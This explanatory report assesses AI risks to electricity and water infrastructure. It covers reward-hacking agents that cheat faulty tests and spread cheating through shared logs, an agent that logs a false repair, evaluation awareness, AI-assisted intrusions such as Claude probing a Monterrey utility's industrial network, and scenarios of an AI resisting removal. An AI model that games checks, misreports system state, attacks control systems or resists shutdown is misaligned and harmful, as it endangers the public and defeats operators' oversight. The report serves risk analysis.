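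Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points to a similar trend in Anthropic's own audits, where awareness of being tested appeared to affect a choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often when the results are real.

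All these tests used hacking challenges, in which the agent is assigned to attack a computer and only has to choose a permitted target. Grid operators aren't asked to attack computers, so the 60% figure can't be applied to a control room. The gap between what a model says and what it does is more likely to carry over to grid operation, because it doesn't obviously depend on the subject of the task. Nobody has yet tested this on a simulated grid.

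### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents in *NRT-Bench* worked as a team, and a large utility might run many more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents pick up rule-breaking from one another. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent received a programming problem with a test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade cheating on the test and required agents to stop and report if they could not complete the task.

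When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though nothing marked the cheat as accepted.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, and 82% did when it was marked as accepted.

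Regularly handing work over to a fresh agent might limit the spread of cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in 70% of cases if they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted.

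The study is weak evidence about how often cheating would start in a control room. Most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The agents also had no honest way to pass the faulty test, whereas a grid operator usually has a legitimate way to relieve an overloaded line. Physical measurements would expose some false solutions, such as clearing an alarm without reducing the current.

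Only contingency analysis can show whether the grid complies with the N-1 rule; meters cannot. If an agent found a way to pass that analysis without restoring the margin, nothing might look wrong until the next line failed. By then, other agents that read the shared log could have copied the approach. This part of grid operation most resembles Vaid's experiments, because software determines whether the work is acceptable.

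### Why it could happen in a control room

The best argument that an AI operator would misbehave starts with the British incident, in which the agents had a hard task, the intended solution seemed unavailable, and other actions were within reach. A grid emergency can create the same conditions and add a deadline. The approved remedies may not clear an overload in time, while an agent connected to SCADA has many other commands available. If training has taught a model to finish its task and to find reasons why its method is acceptable, that tendency would matter most in an emergency.

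A harmful step may not look like an attack. In 2003, two neighbouring utilities had different emergency limits for the same line. An agent that needed to clear an alarm in that situation could decide that the higher limit was correct and give a plausible reason. An agent in a simulated home has already done something similar on a smaller scale, outside hacking and programming, when it recorded a false device status and counted it as a repair. Six of the eight models in AISI's larger experiment attempted an attack at least once, so the problem is not confined to one model or developer. Good test results may also overstate how well the newest models would behave in real operation.

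Nobody has tested this argument's assumption that an agent would treat a grid's safety rules as it treated the limits of a hacking exercise. Models may have learned that such exercises reward unusual solutions, and they may be more careful with a task that plainly affects the public.

### How much narrow permissions would prevent

An agent can't take a harmful step if it has no means of taking it, so limiting its means can prevent harm even when nobody knows its aims. The attack in July needed open internet access, new accounts and contact with strangers. A grid assistant restricted to nine approved tools, like the one in Greece, has none of these. Thapa and colleagues call this approach bounded deployment, in which the owner limits the AI's authority, its connections and the damage it can do, and keeps a way to undo its actions. In its October summary of the investigation, AISI (2026) likewise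 says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) offers some support. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found only four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In all four, the models had internet access they were not supposed to have. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence about harmful steps that agents took with tools they were allowed to use.

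In the same four incidents, the models were told in their instructions that they were offline, but a configuration error had left them connected. Amazon similarly attributed its coding agent's outage to an engineer having broader permissions than expected. A utility would have to test the actual limits on its AI operator, because such an error would not appear in the AI's instructions or the utility's own records.

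A more basic difficulty is that running a grid requires dangerous commands. A utility can deny an AI operator access to the internet, email and protection settings without making it less useful, but an operator that can't open breakers or cut off customers can't do its job in an emergency. In *NRT-Bench*, software blocked the most dangerous actions and other high-impact actions needed approval, but the teams, which had been deceived, still lost safety functions. Under the same limits, a misaligned agent could take the same permitted actions, or fail to act when necessary.

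Narrow permissions would therefore probably have prevented the British incident, and they would rule out similar attacks from a control room if the utility configured them correctly. They would do less against an agent that misused the commands it needed or misreported the grid's condition. For those cases, the utility would need software that checks each command's likely effect on the grid before sending it, using measurements the agent can't change. The utility would need this check even if the agent only advised operators, because it could still persuade a person to send the wrong command.

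## Tests and recorded cases of AI-assisted attacks on control systems

People can also use AI to break into control systems that others run. US agencies and a security company described such cases in 2026, and researchers have tested the same ability in exercises. Knowing what attackers achieved without AI helps in judging what it adds.

### Ukraine in 2015 and Poland in 2025

In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, attributes the attack to Russia. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the control centres took months to recover fully.

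On 29 December 2025, attackers struck about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged control equipment at the farms and cut the links that grid companies use to monitor the farms. But the farms kept generating and the heat stayed on, so no customers lost service. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) covers the attack in a chapter on noteworthy incidents and near misses.

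Neither attack depended on AI. Skilled teams could already reach control systems, given enough time, and the attackers in Ukraine had spent months inside the companies' networks. AI would make a difference if it shortened that preparation or allowed less skilled people to do it.

### The British industrial range

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two cyber ranges that AISI built to measure how far AI agents can get without human help. One imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. The study covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the industrial range, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third.

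Results improved quickly that spring, when AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Corporate range (32 steps) | Industrial range (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Best models up to February 2026 | Never completed, 16 steps on average | Never completed, 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |
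| Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the April version of the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the industrial range, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version became the first model to complete the range. This was a later stage of the same model, so a government that tested only newly announced models would have missed the change.

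Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the result probably understates what the best models could do on this test range by December 2026.

The ranges were also easier than a real utility. They were small, the agent started with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. Setting off an alarm had no consequences, so an agent could fail repeatedly and keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and after each failed attempt the defenders detect the attacker and shut it out for good with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

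*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

With *p* at 30% and no defenders, an attacker that keeps trying will eventually succeed. If defenders catch half of the failed attempts, its chance of ever succeeding falls to 46%, and if they catch 90%, it falls to 32%. Real defenders might also stop attempts that would otherwise have worked, lowering *p*. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and response, which would test this directly.

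### More computing, less expertise

The agents also did better when AISI let them work for longer, which it measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). On the corporate range, the best model of February 2026 completed 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* notes that the person running the agent needs no particular technical skill to give it more tokens. Paying for more tokens can therefore replace some of the expertise an attacker used to need.

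Counting steps can make an attack look closer to completion than it is. The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole range. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.

AISI has also given models shorter hacking tasks to estimate the longest task they can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. They completed almost all of the longest tasks, so the suite, which had only six tasks of eight hours or more, could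 no longer measure their limit.

These tasks involved ordinary computer security, not industrial equipment. They are still relevant because an attacker often has to cross a utility's office network to reach its OT, and the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in that part of the industrial range.

### RAND's trial with 157 people

AISI's ranges show what an agent can do alone. AISI also commissioned a trial from RAND, a research institute, to find out how much AI helps non-experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which compared 157 participants, half with AI tools and half without. The exercises included three attacks carried out from start to finish.

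AI access made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with technical skills. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences could have been due to chance.

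The trial could still have missed a real benefit from AI. If each group had included 40 novices and about half of them had completed the attack, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of up to 22 percentage points, so a real benefit of 18 points could have gone undetected. On the harder attacks, almost everyone failed with or without AI. The AI tools were therefore not enough for those attacks, but the results don't measure how much closer they brought anyone to success.

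AI helped novices mostly at the beginning. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue. Model refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older than those that completed AISI's ranges. A repeat with current models could give a very different result, particularly if the novices could hand the whole attack to an agent. Their success would then depend mainly on the agent's skill rather than their own ability to understand and carry out each step.

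### The water utility in Monterrey

The most detailed public case of an AI-assisted attempt on a control system comes from Mexico. In February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered files that an unknown attacker had used against several Mexican government organisations. They asked Dragos, an OT security company, to examine the files concerning a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

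The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026. Anthropic's Claude planned much of the intrusion and wrote the software for it, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the data the attacker collected. When the attacker told Claude to explore the office network, Claude recognised on its own that part of it led towards the utility's industrial network, and identified this as a valuable target. It then looked for a way in and tried it, but the access controls held. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial network.

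Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker had meant to target operational technology (OT) or knew much about it. Claude supplied that knowledge within hours, which Dragos says would usually take considerably longer. Obscurity therefore protects a utility's industrial systems less than before, because an intruder who came for office data may now find them.

Claude used only publicly known methods and quickly improved its software when something failed. That was enough to compromise a large part of the office network but not to get past the boundary with OT. One failed attempt doesn't show how strong that boundary was, or whether it would have stopped a more capable model.

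### Water systems in the United States

Six months later, attacks on American water systems did reach control equipment. Between 26 and 28 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. By the end of the month the FBI had counted at least seven affected states, and a few days later ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported at least a dozen.

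The most severe documented effects on a town's water supply were in Braham, Minnesota, which has about 1,700 residents. The attack shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*). The town relied on water stored in its tower and asked residents to use less. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. City officials said the attack caused no physical damage and did not affect water quality (WaterWorld, *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*).

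In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews kept the water running while the control system's communications were down. Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water notice after a pump station failed. The attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, according to an alert from the US agency CISA cited in The Record's *CISA warns of spike in attacks on water systems*.

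There were fewer outages than affected systems, because Minnesota's IT agency counted a system as affected if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, even if customers noticed nothing. Stored water and manual operation limited the harm in the places that lost control.

Officials have not said that AI played any part in these attacks. CISA's alert, as The Record describes it, doesn't mention AI. McLaughlin describes a project to train AI agents to defend water systems, but no use of AI by the attackers. The attackers mostly reached equipment that lacked basic protection, so they wouldn't have needed AI. The US government had not officially named a culprit by mid-August, although security experts and some federal officials suspected Iran.

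### The August and December warnings

On 19 August, three weeks after the water attacks, US agencies including the National Security Agency did report that attackers were using AI-written scripts against programmable logic controllers in the United States (NSA, 2026). The targets were in energy, water, chemicals, food production and other sectors. The advisory calls the threat active, but it describes the activity as reconnaissance and the development of attack capabilities. It mentions equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible consequences.

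*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. The agencies also thought the attackers were probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. Their advisory does not identify the attackers. Greig treats the advisory as a sign that the summer's campaign had spread beyond water, but the agencies did not publicly link the AI-written scripts to the July outages.

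A second warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), followed on 5 December. It says that since at least October, attackers have used AI agents against organisations around the world, including in several critical infrastructure sectors. The agents automate much of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a presidential order requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The term doesn't mean that these agents are more intelligent than people.

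The FBI named no victims or culprits. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at government bodies and infrastructure organisations, but gave no figure. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary by a security news site, adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The warning is evidence that AI-assisted intrusions are common enough to worry the FBI, but not that AI agents are shutting down power or water.

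### Speed and skill

The evidence that AI makes attackers faster is fairly good. In Monterrey, software development that would once have taken days or weeks took hours, and the FBI describes AI-enabled attacks as much faster than human ones. RAND's trial also suggests that AI makes attackers faster, although the differences in speed could be due to chance.

Faster attacks leave defenders less time. If a utility's staff check their security records once a day, an intruder who takes three weeks to find the industrial network will be present for about 21 checks, while one who takes 12 hours has an even chance of finding it before the first check.

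There is less evidence that AI lets unskilled people attack control systems successfully. The agencies' August statement supports the claim, but they published no measurements with it. In Monterrey, the best example of AI replacing specialist knowledge, the attempt on OT failed. In RAND's trial, novices gained most on the easiest attack but almost never completed the harder ones. The strongest evidence for the claim comes from AISI's industrial range, where the agent completed the whole attack without an expert's guidance, though it started with access and faced no defenders.

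The water attacks show that attackers with little skill can succeed against poorly protected systems. When systems have no working protection, AI mostly lets an attacker reach more of them in the same time. Better basic protection would therefore stop many AI-assisted attacks as well as ordinary ones.

### Physical damage

None of these cases shows AI damaging physical equipment. The Monterrey attacker did not reach the industrial network, the August advisory describes preparation, and the December warning describes intrusions that end in stolen data. The only cases from 2026 with physical effects are the water attacks, in which AI may have played no part.

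One reason may be that taking over a computer is only part of causing damage. AISI's range ends after seven simulated steps, whereas a real plant may also have protection systems that act on their own measurements and staff who can take over by hand. In Ukraine, Braham and Plymouth, people working by hand restored or maintained the service. Utilities that cut staff because AI or other automation runs the plant would weaken this manual backup while attackers get faster.

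Another reason may be that the attackers did not want to cause damage yet. The agencies believed that those behind the August activity were preparing for later use. If so, the lack of damage depends partly on the attackers' intentions, which could change quickly in a war or crisis, and is weak evidence that existing barriers would hold.

### Vendors' interests and missing cases

Much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Dragos concludes from the Monterrey intrusion that prevention is no longer enough and that utilities also need to monitor their industrial networks, a service it sells. That advice may still be right, since monitoring might have detected the attacker sooner, but Monterrey is not strong evidence for it because a preventive barrier stopped the attempt on OT. Dragos also says that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure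 and that some public discussion has exaggerated the danger. These statements deserve more weight because exaggerating the danger would help its sales.

Other vendors go beyond the official record. Anomali's *When AI Meets Industrial Control Systems* says the August advisory confirmed that attackers suspected of ties to Iran were using AI-written scripts, but Greig reports that the advisory did not attribute the activity to anyone. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that the activity was the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and that the second half is "cheap once the first half is done". Neither the events in Monterrey nor the August campaign, as the agencies described it, tested that claim.

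Unreported attacks bias the record in the other direction. US officials have warned for years about a hacking group linked to China that hides inside infrastructure networks so it can disrupt them in a future conflict. Such intrusions may not become public until long after they begin. State officials also told McLaughlin that they know little about what is happening in local water systems, many of which can't afford to look for intruders.

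AI's part in an attack is even easier to miss. Investigators know what Claude did in Monterrey because researchers recovered the attacker's own files. Usually they have only what the attacker left on the victim's network, and a script written by AI may look much like one written by a person. They can also wrongly see AI in ordinary software.

This limits what anyone can conclude from the official silence about AI in the water attacks. Suppose there was an even chance that the attackers used AI, and that investigators would have noticed and reported it in one case out of five. The chance that AI was involved, given that they reported nothing, is

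(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

The lack of any mention of AI in the alert lowers the probability that the attackers used it only from 50% to 44%. If investigators would have noticed and reported AI in nine out of ten attacks that used it, the probability would fall to about 9%. A statement that they had examined the attackers' software and found no sign of AI would therefore be much better evidence that none was used than an alert that doesn't mention it.

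## Scenarios and estimates of the largest harms

The attacks on utilities in the summer of 2026 caused only limited disruption, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). Estimates of much larger harms therefore have to come from calculations, invented scenarios or expert opinion.

### A $100 billion blackout

Developers and governments planning costly safeguards for dangerous AI models have to decide which abilities should trigger those safeguards. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined one possible trigger, an AI-enabled attack on the US power grid that causes $100 billion in damage. Its paper *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* concludes that this scenario is a poor choice.

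GovAI estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, which is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. A comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a similar result. That attack cut off 225,000 customers for six hours, or 1.35 million customer-hours, while a week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours. This is about 12,000 times as much disruption, or about 5,000 times if each customer represents two or three people.

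GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI would have to remove. Most attackers instead lack the capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. An AI system that gave this capacity to a low-skilled group would probably pose more serious risks in other fields, so safeguards against those risks should already be in place. The most capable states may already have this capacity. Outside active conflict, fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back, and it is unclear how much AI would change that.

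GovAI considers an attack causing $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier and a more useful threshold. At the same cost per person per day, this would require a blackout affecting 10 million people for a week or 70 million for a day. The accidental blackouts of 2003 and 2025 came close to the one-day figure, each affecting about 50 million people.

Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American applied physics laboratory, expects the spread of solar panels and batteries to multiply the number of targets an attacker would have to disrupt to cause a wide blackout. But a fault in AI software that controls many of these devices as a group could affect them all at once.

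### How to price an outage

The usual calculation starts with unserved energy, which is the electricity customers would have used during the outage. The value of lost load is what customers lose, on average, for each megawatt-hour they don't receive. Economists then add knock-on losses, such as those of a factory that has power but can't get parts:

cost = unserved energy × value of lost load + knock-on losses

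Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a calculator that US utilities and grid operators use for this purpose. It uses households' answers about what they would pay to avoid an outage and businesses' answers about what they would lose in one. These answers are more reliable for an evening without power than for a week, which few people have experienced.

The 2003 blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts of load. Some customers had power back within hours and others waited days. If the average was 24 hours, the unserved energy was

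61,800 × 24 ≈ 1.5 million megawatt-hours

The official investigation put the total cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Dividing by the unserved energy gives about $2,700 to $6,700 per megawatt-hour, including knock-on losses, when US households paid roughly $90 for the same amount of electricity. The estimate would double if the average outage lasted 12 hours instead of the assumed 24. It is also somewhat too low, because the 61,800 megawatts include load in Canada, while the cost covers only the United States.

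US consumer prices have risen by roughly 80% since 2003, so the same losses would be about $7 billion to $18 billion today. An accidental blackout has therefore already caused about $10 billion in losses in today's dollars. Reaching $100 billion would mean keeping far more people without power for a week while repair crews tried to restore it, which helps explain why GovAI considers $10 billion and $100 billion events different in kind.

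| Case | Who loses power | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout of 2003 | About 50 million people, for up to four days | $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States |
| GovAI's scenario | About 100 million people, for roughly a week | $100 billion |
| Scenario by Lloyd's and Cambridge | 93 million people, for hours to weeks | $243 billion to over $1 trillion |
| Estimate by Dragos and Brattle | 100,000 customers, for a day | Nearly $39 million |

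The third row comes from a 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. Insurance Journal reports the number of people affected, and 24/7 Wall St. (2015) reports the range of losses, which include damaged equipment and lost sales. The study's scenario affects about as many people as GovAI's, but its estimated cost is 2.4 to more than 10 times as high. The estimated cost therefore depends heavily on how long the power stays off and which losses it includes.

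The last row comes from a report by Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group, cited in Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. It works out to $390 per customer per day. With 2.5 people per customer, that is about $155 per person per day, close to the $143 in GovAI's scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a sabotage scenario in which about a million customers of a large utility lose power. At $390 per customer per day, that outage would cost $390 million a day and take 26 days to reach $10 billion.

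### Why a week costs more than seven days

Later days of an outage probably cost more than the first, but these rates treat every day alike. On the first day, water towers are full, hospitals have fuel for their generators and food is still cold. As these reserves run out, other services fail. Suppose a blackout costs $1 billion a day, the loss of water adds $1 billion a day from the third day, and failures in health care and fuel supply add $2 billion a day from the fifth. A week then costs 7 + 5 + 6 = $18 billion, or 18 times as much as a one-day blackout.

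Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, cites a 2018 study by a US government advisory council, which noted that a hospital that gets its power back early may still be unable to function if the water and sewage systems it needs are down. The council also found that nobody had a good understanding of how services depend on one another or how long each could last without electricity. Estimates for long blackouts are therefore much less certain than those for short ones.

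If cost rises this way, a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people could cost more than GovAI's $100 billion, because GovAI's daily figure is no higher than the Dragos and Brattle estimate for a single day. But some losses shrink over time, because people make postponed purchases later and factories can catch up with overtime.

### Fear of retaliation

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that the United States would respond to a direct attack, and "not necessarily only in cyberspace". The threat of retaliation deters attacks best in peacetime. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 the United States blacked out Caracas by manipulating control systems while its forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The United States was already using force, and Venezuela had little means of striking back.

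Terrorist groups and other non-state attackers may fear retaliation less than governments do, as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out. So far these groups have had less capacity to attack than governments, but AI could change that. AI could also help a state hide its part in an attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that this would weaken the threat of retaliation and could make attacks more likely.

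The threat of retaliation can't deter accidents. Nakasone also raised the possibility that a state with hidden access to American food or water systems could lose control of an AI agent there and cause an unintended outage. Experts who spoke to Axios tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

### Probabilities from experts

Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, wrote in November 2026 that it was managing money on the assumption of "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote this figure in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* and add that more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security unanimously expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The fund's figure is an assumption for investing, and an investor may prefer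 preparing for a disaster that never comes to being caught unprepared. An attack on banks could also destabilise the economy without cutting off anyone's power or water.

A group of experts in Australia gave higher odds, but for a much lower threshold of harm. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* reports a 40–50% chance that, within five years, AI will cause "moderate" or greater harm by giving people access to dangerous capabilities. Moderate harm means more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs. By the Dragos and Brattle estimate, cutting off 100,000 customers for about 12 hours would meet that threshold. The dangerous capabilities also include biological weapons, so the figure is not a forecast for infrastructure alone.

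Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, found few specifics behind this warning. Amodei appeared to be extrapolating from an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test with their safety filters off. Some security specialists agreed that swarms could already do billions of dollars in damage. Others replied that the internet consists of too many different networks for a single takeover. The test shows that agents can break into a real company, but it falls far short of showing that they could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

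### RAND's Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise simulating a crisis in which AI agents control physical systems. The runs began in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

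The story opens with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators find that AI agents acted on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, so the advisers have to guess their goals.

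The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they thought China had attacked, they wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If they thought the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both, so if it wrongly blamed China in the first week, it could lose the Chinese help it needed a week later.

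In all four runs, the participants wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems. They didn't know which systems those were, and they doubted that the government could shut them down, because private companies own and build most of them. They also couldn't say what the side effects would be. Disconnecting a waterworks to keep the agents out, for example, could leave a city without water. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could damage the infrastructure they were trying to save.

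The exercise is useful evidence of how officials might react and what they would lack. It can't show whether agents could seize these systems, because RAND wrote the seizure into the scenario. RAND also didn't estimate how likely such a crisis is. It chose the scenario because the possible harm is very large, and acknowledged that it is unclear how a loss of control would come about.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of loss-of-control scenarios, including one in which an AI system responsible for security locks administrators out and resists removal. It bases the estimate for that scenario on the damage Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have done had each struck the whole United States. This could overstate the cost, because hurricanes destroy buildings that a software failure would leave standing, or understate it, because crews from other regions help after a hurricane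 but would be busy at home in a nationwide failure.

### Infrastructure and lasting loss of control

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues that AI able to carry out an entire attack on infrastructure by itself could do harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons and might be easier to obtain. Such an attack would be a catastrophe, but people could eventually overcome it and still be in charge, so it differs from a permanent loss of human control.

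Dependence is a more convincing route to lasting loss of control. Suppose an AI system runs a country's grid and its owners stop trusting it. If the control-room staff left years ago, switching the AI off would cause a blackout. The AI wouldn't have to threaten anyone, because on any given day keeping it running would look safer than switching it off. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that human operators are now a non-digital barrier between attackers and physical effects, and that they help systems recover. A utility that replaced them would lose both benefits, whether the threat was a hacker or its own AI.

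The main objection is that AI depends on electricity, replacement chips and repair crews. An AI system that blacked out a country would soon run on backup generators. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes data centres as increasingly attractive targets for sabotage and attack, so people would have ways to fight back. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that a swarm's need for computing power is "a clear leash". Companies can cut off access to commercial models, and someone has to pay for the computers that run open ones.

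People can also keep a badly damaged grid going. Ukraine's energy system suffered 1,225 attacks in 2025, according to Power Magazine, which cites World Bank damage estimates of more than $20 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024), written before the heaviest of these attacks, reports that the authorities had prevented a wholesale collapse and kept critical services running, though with cuts. Bomb damage is harder to repair than most software failures. But Ukraine had experienced crews who could trust their control rooms, and a country fighting its own AI operator might not have such crews.

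These objections apply mostly to scenarios in which an AI wrecks infrastructure. An AI that kept everything running would keep receiving electricity, chips and repairs for as long as people went to work. Repair crews could refuse to help it, but their own towns would lose power too. Much would depend on whether utilities could still run the grid by hand or with older software, and on whether they all used the same AI. In the United States, thousands of separate owners run power and water systems, which makes it harder to take them all over at once.

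*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that accounts of AI catastrophe rarely set out the steps from present abilities to disaster. In scenarios where AI controls infrastructure, the missing step is how it could do without human labour. Until robots can repair power lines and make chips, control of infrastructure is more likely to make an AI system hard to remove than to let it rule without people.

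### Coercion by those lawfully in charge

A government that already controls its utilities could use them to repress its population without having to break into them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the dangers of powerful AI described in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) include armies of automated drones and AI surveillance in undemocratic countries. Power and water could be less visible tools of repression. A government could black out a district during a protest or ration water according to loyalty, and could present either as a technical fault.

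Today such orders pass through engineers and control-room staff, any of whom might refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If an order needs 20 people to cooperate, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 comply is about 12% (0.9²⁰). An obedient AI operator would remove most of these people from the process.

Real staff would probably resist less than this. People tend to do what their colleagues do, and a manager can replace someone who refuses. In January 2011, Egypt's government had the country's internet providers cut off almost all service within hours. AI would add little to a crude shutdown like that.

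AI would add more to coercion that is precise and lasts for months. People would be slow to draw up a daily list of which of 100,000 households get electricity, and they would have many chances to realise what the list was for. Software could do this easily wherever the utility can switch off meters remotely.

A government that could cut off homes without willing control-room staff would still need some cooperation. Crews would have to maintain the equipment, and police would have to deal with angry residents. Hospitals and the government's own supporters often share lines and pipes with the people it wants to punish. Neighbours with generators could help each other, and electricians could reconnect some homes.

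Training the AI to refuse such orders would be difficult, because grid operators sometimes have to cut off a district to save the rest of the system. The command is the same in both cases, so the AI would have to judge the reason for it. A government that controls the AI's information could invent an emergency. This concern rests on reasoning, since there appears to be no public record of anyone using an AI-run utility this way.

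### Gartner's forecast for 2028

Gartner (2026), a research company that sells advice on AI, predicted in February that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its announcement gives no probability or method and does not define "shut down". The underlying report is for clients.

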